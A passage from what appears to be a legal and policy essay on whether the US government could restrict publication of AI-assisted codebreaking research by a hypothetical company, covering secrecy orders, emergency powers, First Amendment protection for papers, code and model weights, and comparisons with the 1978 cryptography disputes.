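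The people who run the program do not seem to think so. The USPTO's November 2025 notice described only yearly renewals, although several emergencies were in force at the time. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) counts a record nine that President Trump declared in the first eight months of his second term. President George W. Bush's emergency declaration after the September 2001 attacks, which Trump was still extending in 2018, named nine provisions on the armed forces and the Coast Guard, but not Section 181. There is no sign that a later declaration has invoked it.

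A president could invoke the emergency clause with one sentence in the Federal Register. Agencies would then not have to reconsider their orders every year, although the emergency would lapse on its anniversary unless the president renewed it. Calder might notice little difference, because agencies seldom drop an order at the yearly review. The clause affects only how long an order lasts, so it would not bring trade secrets or published papers under the Act.

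The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use for sanctions, might reach further. It applies to unusual threats that come largely from abroad, and foreign theft of codebreaking methods could qualify. The president could then block Calder's dealings with particular foreign companies. But Congress has largely exempted "informational materials" such as publications from the act, so it would be a poor basis for stopping a scientific paper.

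### Findings, code and weights as speech

If the government tried to stop Calder from publishing, the company's free-speech defense would be strongest for a paper that explained the method in words and equations. In its 1978 and 1981 opinions, the Justice Department objected to making independent researchers get a license before disclosing technical ideas. Justice Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case also requires immediate damage, and the NSA has weakened the government's position by denying that the recent discoveries pose an immediate and widespread threat. If Calder's method were no more dangerous than those discoveries, a judge would want to know why a ban was urgent. The government would have a much stronger case against a paper that let any reader steal from bank accounts the next day.

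It should not matter much that a model did some of the work. In a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025, at that early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. But Calder's researchers would choose which results to publish and explain them under their own names. Their readers would also have an interest in receiving the information, whoever or whatever produced it.

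Calder's training program has a weaker free-speech claim than the paper because it carries out the method as well as describing it. The Sixth Circuit's decision in Junger's case would help Calder, but it did not settle whether the government can require a license. The government would probably argue, as it did successfully against Karn, that officials are worried about what foreigners can do with the program and not about any idea in it.

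The First Amendment argument is weakest for the weights. Nobody wrote them, and hardly anyone can learn an idea by reading them. The Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which musicians can read. Weights are more like object code, which is meant for machines and whose status the courts left open. Calder could reply that researchers study weights to find out how models work, and share them for that purpose. This would be a good argument for a university laboratory that released a small model for study, but less convincing for a company that released a working codebreaker. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

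Calder would have little defense if it had signed a secrecy agreement. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former Central Intelligence Agency officer who had published a book without the agency's review, even though the government did not claim the book contained classified information.

An informal request can violate the First Amendment too. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors notices about objectionable titles. The notices were supposedly advisory, but a police officer usually followed up in person. The Court unanimously confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into suppressing speech. Calder would therefore have to show that officials had threatened it, and a tactful official would leave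 no evidence of a threat. Outsiders who wanted to read Calder's research would have even more trouble suing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court dismissed a lawsuit over government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not trace their injuries to that pressure.

### How conditions differ from 1978

The academic cryptographers of the late 1970s were few, but they worked for universities that had reasons to defend them. When Bobby Inman telephoned the chancellor in Milwaukee to complain about the campaign for Davida, the chancellor could only gain his faculty's respect by standing firm. The head of an AI company has more to lose by defying the NSA and may be waiting for the government's approval to release a product. Officials can also stop a large share of the most advanced research by persuading three companies. A graduate student, a law professor and an engineer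 acting on his own challenged export controls in court in the 1990s, and none of them had a billion-dollar product that the government could hold up.

The dependence runs in both directions, however, since an agency that punished companies for reporting weaknesses would soon receive fewer reports.

Publicity helped end both secrecy orders in 1978. In 2026 the companies' talks with the government about cryptography stayed private, and according to VandeHei "the secret held for months." Companies already require their staff to keep quiet, so fewer people were free to complain than in 1978.

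The research has also become much more expensive. Anyone with a pencil could work through a small example of RSA in 1977. Suppose that training Calder's model takes 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold above which a 2023 executive order required companies to report their training runs. A single chip that performs a million billion operations a second would need about 3,200 years. A company with 100,000 such chips could finish in less than 12 days. Few organizations can do this research, and their data centers are hard to hide, so it is easier to control than academic cryptography was.

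But the expense limits only who can train the model. An attack found with it may be a few pages of mathematics, which a student can check and copy as easily as the RSA report. Running stolen weights also costs much less than training the model. If either the attack or the weights get out, the government faces the same problem it had when 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the RSA report.

Inman worried that foreigners would read American papers, but officials in 2026 also have to worry that foreigners will make the same discoveries themselves, especially if Chinese models are as close behind as the estimates in Geo News suggest. Patent figures are a cruder sign of how much work is going on in China. WIPO counted roughly 57,000 generative AI inventions published in patent documents in 2024 and 2025, more than 43,000 of them from inventors in China. These figures measure activity better than quality,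 since DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese AI companies, has no patents in the IFI Claims data.

### Who wants secrecy and who opposes it

The main supporters of secrecy are the intelligence officials who fear Chinese theft, and Sam Altman accepts their authority over codebreaking research. Jay Clayton makes the case more diplomatically, and VandeHei quotes him as calling cooperation between the companies and the government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security." Both spies and criminals could misuse the research, and even Anthropic and OpenAI, which defend it, accept some secrecy about its results.

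This case is stronger for weights than for ideas. A rival laboratory may discover Calder's method for itself within a few months, so keeping the method secret might gain very little. But the rival would still have to pay to train its own model. A thief who takes Calder's weights avoids that cost and doesn't need to understand the method. Guarding the weights would therefore keep the ability from many people who could never have developed it, and would interfere less with scientific discussion than keeping the method secret would.

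Castro expects restrictions on research to weaken security and opposes them for that reason, as do the experts and technology companies in Geller's report. Castro also points out that governments have their own reasons to want weaker protection for private messages. Britain and Australia can already compel technology companies to give them technical help. On 3 December 2026, Canada's Senate passed a bill with similar requirements.

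Secrecy would also deprive AI companies of outside checks on their work. When Anthropic published its attack on two of the post-quantum standards, independent cryptographers could read the papers and confirm that the standards were still secure in practice. Only a small group can check the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the government. The companies and the agencies that asked for secrecy say these weaknesses pose no immediate threat, and the public has to trust them. They may well be right, but a mistake would be harder to catch.

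The same problem affects the safety of the models themselves. Even VandeHei says it is "not entirely clear" why officials keep quiet about the models they have reportedly rejected or pulled back. If one of those models had a dangerous flaw, other companies may be training models with the same flaw, and outside researchers who could help fix it don't know it exists.
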